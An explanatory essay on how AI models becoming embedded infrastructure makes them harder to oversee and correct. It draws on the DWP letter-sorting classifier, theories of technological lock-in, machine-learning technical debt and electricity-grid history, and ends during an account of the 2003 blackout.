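# How AI becoming invisible infrastructure changes oversight and correctability

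## What it means for AI to become infrastructure

Infrastructure is a shared system, such as an electricity grid, water main or telephone network, that supports other activities and that its users seldom notice until it fails. AI models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer, are starting to play a similar role in offices, public services and other software. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that AI is becoming essential to running power, transport and communications in the United States, and that safeguards must be in place before changing course becomes too difficult. The concern behind such warnings is that people who rely on a model without noticing it will be slow to see its faults, and that once enough other things depend on the model, it will be hard to correct or stop, even for people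 with the authority to do so.

The sorting of post shows how this could happen. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry that pays benefits and state pensions, receives a great deal of what its staff call whitemail, meaning letters that are not on a DWP form and for which the department has no automatic handling rules. Some come from people in serious trouble. Anderton, who leads delivery at the department's joint team with the consultancy Accenture, explained in a set of slides that the team built a tool for these letters because so much miscellaneous post put DWP at greater risk of reaching its most vulnerable claimants too late. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a public transparency record from November 2025, describes the tool. Software takes in about 25,000 scanned letters a day, converts handwriting and type into machine-readable text and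 removes personal details. A model then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, including domestic abuse and risk of suicide. Matching letters go onto a daily list, which an analytics team assesses before passing it to staff who can help. The others get one of nine labels, such as "change of address", so that staff can send them to the right benefit line.

At DWP the tool still supplements the ordinary casework processes, and the department reports that it replaces none of them. If it stopped tomorrow, staff would lose an early warning and some speed.

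Suppose, though, that a department like this one runs such a tool for two years and it works well. A manager notices that the daily list catches urgent letters sooner than the clerks do, and moves some clerks to the telephones. The department then promises that someone will act on any mention of self-harm within one working day, which it can do only because the list arrives each morning. New recruits learn to start from the list, and the people who knew how to sort by hand retire. The department now depends on the model, though nobody decided that it should. *AI as Infrastructure* (Thompson, 2026) uses the DWP letters to argue that an organisation depends on a sorting system once managers have arranged staffing and backlog targets around it. DWP has kept its old process, so its case doesn't show the full sequence, but each step is one that a sensible manager might take. Embedding here means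 building a model into software, work routines, contracts and staffing until they depend on it.

### Star and Ruhleder's eight properties

The standard account of how a technology becomes infrastructure comes from *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996). Star and Ruhleder studied the Worm Community System, a digital library for some 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny nematode, and interviewed more than 100 of them at 25 laboratories. Most respondents liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and many used the young World Wide Web instead. The system never became infrastructure, so being a good shared tool was evidently not enough. Star and Ruhleder concluded that infrastructure is a relation between a system and what people do with it, so the useful question is when something is infrastructure, and for whom. For example, the water supply is infrastructure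 for a cook making dinner, but for a plumber it is the thing being worked on.

They gave infrastructure eight properties. It is *embedded* inside other structures and technologies, and *built on an installed base*, meaning the equipment, software, contracts and skills already in place, as when optical fibre is laid along old railway lines. Theories of momentum and lock-in start from the installed base, because whatever is built on it soon becomes part of it. Both properties describe AI models well. DWP's classifier sits behind an existing scanning unit, receives letters through an existing data link and runs on Amazon's servers. Infrastructure also has *reach* beyond a single event or site. An AI model can reach many sites, since copies of it can serve any number of offices at once. Its reach over time is harder to judge. Providers release new models every few months, but a customer who holds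 a copy can keep it for years. DWP, for example, uses BART, which researchers at Facebook published in 2019.

Here, *transparent in use* means that users can focus on their task rather than the tool, and need not assemble the tool afresh each time. (In AI policy, "transparent" usually means open, which is nearly the opposite.) A chatbot fits this definition poorly because its user opens it on purpose, composes a request and judges the reply. A model inside a mail system fits much better. The same model may therefore be infrastructure in one product and a plain tool in another, as the relational account allows.

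That account fits the people who write to DWP less well. Star and Ruhleder held that people learn infrastructure as part of membership in a group. Newcomers find it strange at first and come to take it for granted. This is how office staff learn which tasks to hand to a model. The letter writers belong to no such group and never encounter the model, though it affects how soon someone attends to them.

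Infrastructure is also *tied to conventions*. Generations of typists learned the QWERTY layout, and computer keyboards inherited its limitations. DWP's nine labels could become similarly hard to change if managers began to organise teams by them. *Embodying standards* fits AI less well. A kettle that works on one company's electricity works on another's, whereas AI models have fairly standard ways of connecting (software sends text and gets text back) but no standard behaviour. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies may be costly to move to another. In the letter tool, for example, BART can sort text into categories it wasn't trained on. The software turns each label into a statement and scores how strongly the letter implies it. The developers had to find by trial which synonyms for a label, and which score thresholds,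 gave good results with BART, and there is little reason to expect those settings to suit another model.

The last property, *visible on breakdown*, fits AI worst and matters most for oversight. People notice a power cut or an unreachable model. But a model can also have a silent fault, which worsens its results without stopping the service or raising an alarm. If DWP's classifier began to miss one kind of plea for help, the list would still arrive every morning, only slightly shorter. Someone has to look for a fault like this to find it. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), an earlier application of the eight properties to AI, keeps the classic view that breakdown exposes infrastructure, which is too optimistic for silent faults.

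### The layers between a user and a model

Whether an organisation would look for problems in an AI system, and whether it could act on what it found, depends on its place in the supply chain. The provider supplies a model and the deployer builds it into a product or service, but other organisations supply what these two rely on or act as intermediaries between them.

| Layer | Who runs it | What they can see | What they can change |
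|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Chip makers, data-centre operators, electricity companies | Load and hardware faults | How much computing is available |
| Cloud | Firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Traffic and the health of their machines | Prices and hosting terms |
| Model | The provider | Training data and test results, but seldom what becomes of an answer | The model and its baseline rules |
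| Programming interface, through which other software sends requests | Usually the provider or a cloud firm | Which customers send requests, and how many | Usage limits and the versions on offer |
| Application | The deployer | Its own instructions, inputs and outputs | Instructions, filters, choice of model |
| Work routine | Managers and staff | What happens to people as a result | Staffing, deadlines, how much anyone checks |

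*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that each participant generally sees and controls only what it manages itself. In its hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside company's classifier flags a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee's passing moment of stress ends up as a formal report. An auditor who tested any one of these components alone might find nothing wrong with it. Publishing the provider's model would not be enough either, since the software around it can stay closed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same gap for users, who know best what they want the AI for, and therefore how a failure would harm them,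 but may not know about limitations discovered further up the chain.

Control is also unequal. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a study of how written instructions steer language models, providers set baseline rules that neither developers nor users can override. Application developers' instructions come next, and users' preferences rank lowest. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability, places the usual point of failure between deployer and provider. A deployer can direct its own engineers and reviewers, but with the provider it can only switch models, invoke the contract or rely on regulatory duties.

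DWP avoids part of this. It runs BART in its own rented space in Amazon's cloud, with no internet connection, so the model's original developer cannot alter it or take it away, but nobody upstream will repair it either.

### Oversight, correctability and the four corrections

Oversight means that the people responsible for a model can tell where it is used, what it does and when it goes wrong. Correctability is the ability to change or stop a deployed model in good time and without too much expense or disruption. An organisation can have one without the other.

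Another DWP system shows the difference between oversight and correction. Since 2021 the department has used a model to flag risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP's own fairness analysis found the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over to a human reviewer, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. The model also referred foreign nationals more often than British ones, but reviewers rejected the same share of both groups, so the age result is the clearer sign of a fault. The department conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and said it would retrain it. By then the model had been running for nearly five years. Oversight had found the problem, though late, but DWP still had to retrain the model and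 repeat the analysis.

*Retraining*, one of four possible corrections, changes a model's behaviour through further training. DWP retrains the letter tool only to fine-tune a response or to handle a change such as a new type of form.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of a model or the software around it. It works only if someone has kept the earlier version and knows which version is running now. DWP entered "N/A" for the model version in the letter tool's record, though it names the variant of BART elsewhere.

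*Replacement* moves a task from one model to another. DWP already has candidates, having considered several alternatives to BART, including simple pattern-matching rules. Each would need its own settings and tests. The original tests used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. Once the tool was live, staff checked its output by hand every day. Repeating all this is modest work for a sorting tool, but it would be far more for a model that does a dozen jobs, each in a different department.

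*Shutdown* stops a model from running, with or without a substitute. Withdrawal is a provider's or customer's decision to end use of a model by replacing it or shutting it down. Shutdown is technically the simplest correction, since an engineer can switch off the servers, but the organisation may not be able to cope with the result. If DWP shut its model down today, the letters would go through ordinary casework. In the imagined department with its one-day promise, people would have to read 25,000 letters a day. At an assumed two minutes a letter, that is more than 830 hours of reading a day, the work of about 110 full-time clerks whom the department no longer has. A manager who learned that the model was missing some suicidal writers might well leave it on, because the department would still find more of them with a faulty list than with a pile of unread letters.

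The manager's choice would be easier with a fallback, meaning a tested way to carry on when a model is unavailable, using another model, simpler software or people. Testing is essential because clerks named in a contingency plan who have not sorted post for two years are a weak fallback.

### Wide use and dependence

AI is widely used. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Among US businesses, 24.6% reported using AI between 21 September and 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Traffic through the programming interface to Google's models is a closer measure of how embedded AI has become, because these requests come from other software. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026)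 reported that this traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, 40% more than three months earlier. However, token counts don't show how much of the traffic serves essential tasks rather than trivial ones.

Dependence on AI means that something would stop or get worse if the model went away, and the best survey of firms suggests little such dependence. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. That is far above the Census Bureau's figure, and the paper notes that published estimates of adoption differ more than tenfold, depending on whom researchers ask and how. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported that it had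 made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

Judging by those answers, most firms could have given up AI at the start of 2026 without much trouble. But hours of use measure only the time people knowingly spend with a tool, and an embedded model may require none. According to DWP, neither the public nor DWP staff interact with the letter tool while it runs. A department could rely completely on such a tool while its executives truthfully reported using AI for an hour and a half a week.

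## Why embedded technology is hard to correct, in theory

Long before AI models existed, historians and economists tried to explain why established technologies are hard to change. Most attributed the difficulty more to the people and organisations around a technology than to the technology itself. They disagree about whether people who stay with a poor technology are trapped or have decided that switching isn't worthwhile. The difference matters for AI because a fault will remain, even after someone finds it, if nobody has good reason to repair it.

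### Momentum and the dilemma of control

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, studied the early electricity industry and concluded that a power system includes more than turbines and high-voltage lines. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he also included the utilities' managers, university departments of electrical engineering, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. A system of this kind acquires what he called technological momentum. In his 1983 definition, quoted in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018), the machines and the organisations around them have "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity". The metaphor comes from physics, where a heavy moving body is hard to turn. Engineers who trained on one system, bankers who lent against its revenue and regulators who wrote rules for it all have reasons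 to want more of the same, even if nobody forbids the alternatives.

Hughes found a small example of this in the career of Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass for ships. Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to set up a company as well as invent a device.

Momentum is a descriptive term with no unit of measurement, so it can easily rename persistence instead of explaining it. Momentum can also run out. Hughes thought this took something as large as a war, but Sovacool and colleagues point to later research in which regulation and social movements, together with new technology, had the same effect. They add phases of reconfiguration, contestation and decline to Hughes's account, with America's electric streetcars as one example of decline. The theory therefore gives no reason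 to think an embedded technology is permanent, but it suggests that changing one late in its life requires changing people and institutions as well as equipment.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, focused on when people learn of a technology's harms. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the dilemma from his 1980 book. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its *control cost*, and advised choosing technologies for which it is low. This meant keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding long lead times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. He found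 those warning signs in nuclear power, the space shuttle and large irrigation schemes.

AI models show some of these signs but not others. Training a leading model takes a lot of capital and specialised data centres, but a deployer can sometimes change the model that its software calls by editing one line of configuration. Most of the effort then goes into checking whether everything still works.

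Collingridge's dilemma also assumes that harms become apparent in time, which is doubtful when a fault is silent. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than his version of it. The article cites another formulation that stresses uncertainty more than sequence, and this formulation suits embedded models better. DWP found the apparent age bias in its benefit-advances model by testing for it, and time alone would have revealed little. An organisation can therefore have a model that has become expensive to change and still not know about the harms it causes.

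### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Unlike these two theories, a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur gives a point at which change becomes difficult. The working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out the reasoning step by step, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is the published version.

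Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Half of the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. They buy one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out, so they cannot wait. Each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Both technologies improve with use, because experience leads to better versions. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

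Puffert, in *Path dependence*, a survey of this research, gives a set of payoffs for the model. They can be written as follows, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier buyers who chose A and B:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R type | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| S type | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

The built-in preference is worth 2, and each earlier buyer adds 0.1. For an S-type buyer, A is therefore better than B by 0.1(*a* − *b*) − 2, which is positive only when A leads by more than 20. Once A leads by 21, S-type buyers choose it too. R-type buyers were already choosing it, so every later sale widens the lead and the market is locked in to A. In the same way, the market locks in to B if B gets 21 ahead.

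Until then, the lead behaves like a running count of heads against tails, rising by one with each R-type buyer and falling by one with each S-type buyer. If indifferent buyers follow their natural preference, the lead is certain to reach 21 in one direction eventually, which takes 441 buyers on average (21 squared). One technology then gets all the new sales, and the order in which people's old machines happened to break determines which one.

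In the model, the effect of an intervention also depends on its timing. If a government subsidises B by 0.5 per buyer from the start, S-type buyers now keep choosing B until A leads by 26, R-type buyers start choosing B when it leads by only 16, and B's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%. If the government waits until A leads by 50, the same subsidy changes nobody's choice, because S-type buyers then gain 3 by choosing A, and they gain 8 once A leads by 100. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that has lost, while large ones may drive out the winner.

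This kind of lock-in requires the gains from adoption to keep growing. Arthur noted that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of experience level off. AI models surely have some gains from adoption, such as the tools, instructions and staff skills built around a popular model, but it is unclear how soon these level off. Two assumptions of Arthur's model also don't hold for AI, because providers own their models and can price them as they like, and a deployer isn't permanently bound to its first choice.

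### The dispute over harmful lock-in

Neither technology in that example is better for everyone, so there is no great harm in the market settling on one. Arthur's more worrying example has only one type of buyer. Technology A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and B is worth 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and takes A. That makes A slightly better, so the second buyer takes it too, and so does everyone after that. Each buyer makes the best choice available at the time, and if 100 people buy A, the total value to them is 1,495. If all of them had bought B, the total would have been 1,885, or 390 more.

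The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this happens much in practice. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argued that if anyone knows the payoffs, someone can profit from them. Suppose a company owns B. It could pay the first buyer 6 to choose B over A, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 buyers, B would be as attractive as A without any payment, and the company would have spent 63 to produce a gain of 390. It could recover the money by charging later buyers more.

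Liebowitz and Margolis also separated three claims that people often confuse. An old choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out to be a bad one, though nobody could have known that at the time. Or people may have known of a better option and not taken it, even though they could have done so at a reasonable cost. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two cases are common, but counted only the last, which they called third-degree path dependence, as a market failure. They thought it could occur only under very restrictive assumptions, and they disputed the usual examples, including the QWERTY keyboard and the victory of VHS over Betamax video recorders.

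Arthur's defenders mostly replied that this is the wrong test. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, had already written that Arthur's approach applies where people have limited information, so the people choosing a technology don't have the payoff table. Puffert adds that in most of the cases researchers cite, poor foresight made a remedy impossible, and that such outcomes can still be inefficient. Paul David, who made the QWERTY example famous, came to think the idea of third-degree path dependence was incoherent.

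The objection is strong for AI in one respect, which is that model providers compete. A provider with a better model has every reason to pay a customer's switching costs, so a whole industry is less likely to stay for long with a model that its paying customers know is inferior. The objection is much weaker when the fault hurts someone other than the customer, because a rival can't profit from fixing a harm that the buyer doesn't feel.

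### When a correction pays

Suppose that *n* systems depend on one faulty model. If nobody corrects the fault, it will do £5,000 of harm through each system. Correcting it would cost the provider £100,000, and each deployer would then have to spend £3,000 checking and adjusting its own system. The correction is worthwhile overall if 5*n* is greater than 100 + 3*n*, in thousands of pounds, which is true when *n* is above 50.

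| Dependent systems | Harm avoided (£000) | Total cost (£000) | Harm that deployers would bear (£000) | Deployers' own cost (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 130 | 20 | 30 |
| 50 | 250 | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| 100 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The second and third columns show that wider use can make a correction more worthwhile, contrary to the usual worry about embedding. Correcting a widely used model costs more, but it also prevents more harm and spreads the provider's fixed cost over more systems. The repair isn't worth making for ten dependent systems but clearly is for a thousand. If deeper embedding raised the cost per system from £3,000 to more than £5,000, no number of systems would justify the repair. But a fault usually does more damage when an organisation relies heavily on the model, so the harm should rise too, and we can't tell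 from embedding alone which would rise faster.

Deployers have less reason to correct a fault when they pay for the repair but the public bears part of the harm. The last two columns assume that deployers bear only 40% of the harm, or £2,000 per system, and the public bears the rest. Each deployer would then spend £3,000 to save itself £2,000, so it does better to leave the fault alone, whether there are ten dependent systems or a thousand. With a thousand, society would gain £1.9 million from the correction, but no deployer has a financial reason to make it. In this example, deployers would have to bear more than 60% of the harm, for instance through liability, before the repair saved them money.

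Something similar happened on Britain's railways, which carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons, and the law required railways to carry these wagons at set rates or compensate their owners. The savings would also have been small until most of the old wagons were gone. Railways therefore had no profitable way to make the change, and the old wagons stayed in use until the state took over both the railways and the collieries. Another researcher, Van Vleck, put the possible gains much lower, though partly by assuming that the rules and ownership would not change.

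Interests are divided in the same way over DWP's letter-sorting model. If the model missed a certain kind of plea, the department would pay for new tests and settings, while the letter writers would bear most of the harm. DWP might well act anyway, because a public body has duties that a railway company lacks and would want to avoid political embarrassment. But its reason for acting would have to come from those duties, since the letter writers have no contract to cancel.

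### What embedding does to each correction

The calculation above treats each deployer's £3,000 as independent of what happens elsewhere. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google gave reasons to doubt this in their 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Programmers take on technical debt, meaning future maintenance costs, when they build something quickly. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems gather such debt in places where ordinary code checks don't find it. Their paper draws on experience and contains no measurements of cost, and it predates today's language models, but the main mechanisms it describes don't depend on the type of model.

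One difficulty is the principle that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes all its inputs, so a change in one input, the training data or the settings can alter how much weight the model gives to all the other inputs. A programmer can often correct one rule in conventional software without changing the others, but retraining a model offers no such guarantee. Developers who teach a letter-sorting model to recognise one more kind of distress may find that it has become worse at recognising another.

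Retraining a model can also disrupt other systems that use its output. Sculley and colleagues call a system an undeclared consumer if it uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model, perhaps by reading its log files. For example, a model might give a score of 0.6 to letters that prove urgent 80% of the time, and a team in another office might find the scores in a shared file and act on every letter that scores 0.6 or more. If the developers then retrain the model so that 0.6 means a 60% chance of being urgent, the team's threshold will let in many letters that are less likely to be urgent. Its queue will grow, and urgent letters will wait longer. The developers don't know that the team uses the scores, so they can't tell that improving the model has made the service worse.

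Sometimes the dependence is deliberate. A team may adapt a model to a slightly different job by training a small second model to correct its output, rather than training a new model for that job. If someone later repairs the first model, the second keeps correcting an error that is no longer there. Sculley and colleagues warn that a stack of such corrections can deadlock, so that improving any one part makes the whole perform worse. Instructions written for a language model can have the same effect when they contain workarounds for an old model's behavior.

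These connections could change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose every pair of dependent systems adds just £10 to the cost of a correction, to cover the chance that a change in one disturbs the other. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, which add about £50,000 and leave the correction worthwhile. A thousand systems form 499,500 pairs, which add almost £5 million and bring the total cost to about £8.1 million, more than the £5 million of harm. The example exaggerates, because real systems seldom all interact with one another. But wide embedding can still make a correction cost more than the harm it would prevent, even when the same people bear both, provided that the dependent systems also depend on each other.

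*Rollback* is less safe than it looks. The earlier version worked, but with the systems that surrounded it at the time. If deployers have since adjusted their thresholds and instructions to suit the newer version, going back is another change they have to adapt to. Keeping old software ready to run is also risky. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

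For *replacement*, the obstacle is what they call glue code, the software that gets data into and out of a general-purpose package. It can make up 95% or more of a mature system's code, and it tends to fit one package's peculiarities so closely that testing an alternative becomes too expensive. They recommend putting a common interface around the package so that the rest of the software never calls it directly. This makes a new model easy to connect, but the deployer must still redo the settings and tests, as DWP would if it replaced BART.

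*Shutdown* avoids the question of how a new model will behave, but it cuts off every undeclared consumer of the old model's output at once, and some may not fail visibly. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and new ones in its data. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, unaware that a model still relies on them for some products. The same could happen when the missing input is a model's output. If a downstream program treats a missing risk score as zero, switching off the model that produces the scores will make the program treat every case as safe, without raising an alarm.

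### Copies that a fix does not reach

Even a retrained model that works perfectly corrects only the systems that use it. Providers usually release a changed model as a new version and leave the old one as it was. Customers whose software is set to use the latest version get the change automatically, but others have pinned their software, meaning it is set to use one specific version.

Pinning is good practice. For inputs that might change without warning, Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy and moving to the new version only after thorough tests. They also note that frozen copies go stale and that somebody has to maintain several versions at once. A deployer that pins its model avoids unexpected changes, including improvements. The provider can force an update by retiring the old version, but any deployer that has not yet tested the new one then loses its model instead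 of getting a repair.

Fine-tuned derivatives are even harder to correct. A deployer fine-tunes a model by training it further on the deployer's own examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. If the provider later repairs the original model, the derivative stays the same. Adding the provider's weight changes to the derivative might carry the repair across, but they can interfere with the deployer's changes, since each set was worked out without the other. The dependable method is to fine-tune the repaired model and repeat the tests, which requires the deployer to know about the repair and to have kept its training examples.

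Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are the extreme case. Once somebody has copied one onto their own machines, the provider has no technical way to change that copy and often no record that it exists. The provider can only publish a corrected version and a warning. This is true of DWP's copy of BART and of any product whose maker has built in a downloaded model without telling its customers. The people best placed to discover a fault may therefore have no way to reach the people who need to know about it.

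Some users want this independence. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) recommends open weights to governments because a vendor cannot take them away. He is right about that, but a government that uses open weights has to find the model's faults and pay for the corrections itself.

### Three expectations for AI

These theories leave open how far AI will follow the pattern. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take a fairly reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform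 the economy over decades, which leaves time to notice problems and adapt. They want policy to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

If they are right, organisations should still have working manual procedures for important tasks, most serious faults should be discovered while use is limited, and withdrawing a model should be inconvenient but not cause a crisis. Their view is consistent with the accounts of the executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity. The claim is about adoption, so rapid progress in what models can do doesn't refute it. A better objection is that embedding can bypass the slow steps. A software company can add a model to a product that thousands of offices already use without any of them having to decide to adopt AI.

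In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed humans as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. They expect people to lose the leverage this gives them as societies come to depend on AI for these roles. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each step may look sensible to those who take it. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, as when companies that profit from AI use their money to influence the rules for it. They think the process could become irreversible.

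Their argument implies that corrections will get harder with time, even if models become more reliable, because staff who could do the work by hand will leave and not be replaced, organisations that give up a model will fall behind competitors that keep theirs, and complaints from the people affected will carry less and less weight. The imagined department that could no longer sort its own letters shows this on a small scale. Evidence from single organisations is only a limited test of the argument, though, because the argument is about people's influence over whole societies, and voters can keep their power over a minister whose department has lost its clerks.

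A third view is that models are easy to replace but the services they run on are not. Grogan, who holds a version of this view, argues that training a large model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage, that models are becoming a commodity for the firms that build products on them, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic depend for their existence on the cloud companies that supply their computing. He overstates the case when he writes that open models have caught up, since the best of them still trail the leading closed models by some months. But models don't have to be equally good to be interchangeable, as long as several are good enough for the job.

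On this view, a deployer whose software uses a common interface should be able to change models within days or weeks. Leaving a cloud service should take far longer, because the customer's data, access controls, security approvals and monitoring are there too. A failure at one cloud company should also disable several supposedly independent models at once, so a second model on the same cloud would be a poor fallback. The estimate of days or weeks may be too low because of retesting. If Sculley and colleagues are right about glue code and undeclared consumers, connecting the new model may take an afternoon, but establishing that it is safe to use may take months. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude offers a chance to see whether retesting takes longer than connecting a replacement.

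## What electricity grids show

Electricity companies have been building grids since the 1880s, so we can check the theories of lock-in and momentum against more than a century of history. Investigators have also reconstructed the worst failures in detail, often to the second. A grid is a physical machine in which a fault can spread across a continent in minutes, so its history is better evidence about infrastructure in general than about AI.

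### Japan's two frequencies and New York's direct current

Most grids carry alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is the number of complete cycles per second, measured in hertz. All the generators on one AC grid must run at the same frequency, because machines that fall out of step can damage themselves. Eastern Japan uses 50 hertz and western Japan uses 60. In the 1890s a Tokyo company bought 50-hertz generators from Germany, while an Osaka company bought 60-hertz ones from the United States, and each half of the country kept building on the frequency it had started with.

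This is close to Arthur's model of competing technologies. Early purchases settled the outcome, neither frequency was clearly better, and the split did little harm for most of the next century. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled many of the power stations that served Tokyo. Western Japan still had working plants, but their electricity could reach the east only through frequency converters, which turn AC into direct current and then into AC at the other frequency. Hitachi Hyoron, the technical journal of Hitachi, which makes converters, reports that the limited capacity of these links made rolling blackouts unavoidable in parts of the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo.

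Japan has since enlarged the links, which had an initial capacity of 1,200 megawatts (MW). Hitachi announced the opening of a new one in *Completion of Chubu Electric Power Grid Hida Converter Station* (2021), and by 2026 the total had reached 2,100 MW, according to *The construction and system study of the Higashi-Shimizu frequency converter station* (2026). The Higashi-Shimizu station should add 600 MW in 2028, and Mitsubishi Electric expects to have another 300 MW in service by the end of March that year. Seventeen years after the earthquake, Japan could then move 3,000 MW between its two halves, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Goto, Yamashita and colleagues still call for substantial reinforcement of the lines between regions in *Advancement of the Long-Term Transmission Expansion Plan for Achieving Carbon Neutrality* (2026).

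Japan is paying to make the split less harmful, though it could in principle end it. Southern California moved from 50 to 60 hertz in the 1940s, and Ontario moved most of its customers from 25 to 60 hertz in the following decade, with crews altering or replacing motors and clocks district by district. But both had far less equipment to change than Japan has now.

In New York, an old standard did eventually disappear. Thomas Edison's company began selling direct current (DC), which flows in only one direction, in lower Manhattan in 1882. Alternating current (AC) soon proved better for most purposes because transformers can change its voltage cheaply, which makes it easier to send over long distances. The city's utility began moving customers from DC to AC in 1928. An engineer predicted that the job would take 45 years, but it took 79, and Consolidated Edison cut off the last DC supply in November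 2007. Some of the last customers were old buildings with DC lift motors, which they could keep by installing rectifiers to convert the AC supply to DC.

Momentum therefore slowed New York's change from DC to AC but didn't prevent it. One building could give up DC without disturbing its neighbours, whereas a Japanese town can't change its frequency alone. The same company sold both kinds of current in New York, so it would save money by closing the DC network. In Japan, many companies and their customers would bear the cost of unifying the frequencies, and much of the benefit would come only in an emergency. Adapters helped in both places, but New York's rectifiers allowed the utility to stop supplying DC, while Japan's converters make it easier to keep both frequencies.

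### The blackout of August 2003

Everyone involved in those two cases knew about the old standard, but the people running the grid in northern Ohio on 14 August 2003 did not know they had a problem. By the end of that afternoon, a blackout had hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its control room operators could not follow every reading, so they relied on software that raised an alarm when equipment changed state or passed a limit. Shortly after 14:14, the software stalled while processing one event, new readings piled up, and the alarms stopped. FirstEnergy had no way to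 alert its staff that the alarm system had failed, so the operators assumed that no alarms meant no problems.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's offices |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are already falling | The alarm software stalls |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility telephones at 14:32, but the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | | The main server fails, then the backup |
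| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm sounds |
| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm sounds |
| 15:41 to 15:42 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line fails and the cascade begins | |

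The backup server did not help because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and it failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic messages that servers were down but did not tell the operators. When the staff restarted the main server, its diagnostics showed every program running, including the alarm program, which was still stuck. Nobody asked the control room whether alarms were coming through. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, though investigators could not establish whether he wrote the entry then or later.

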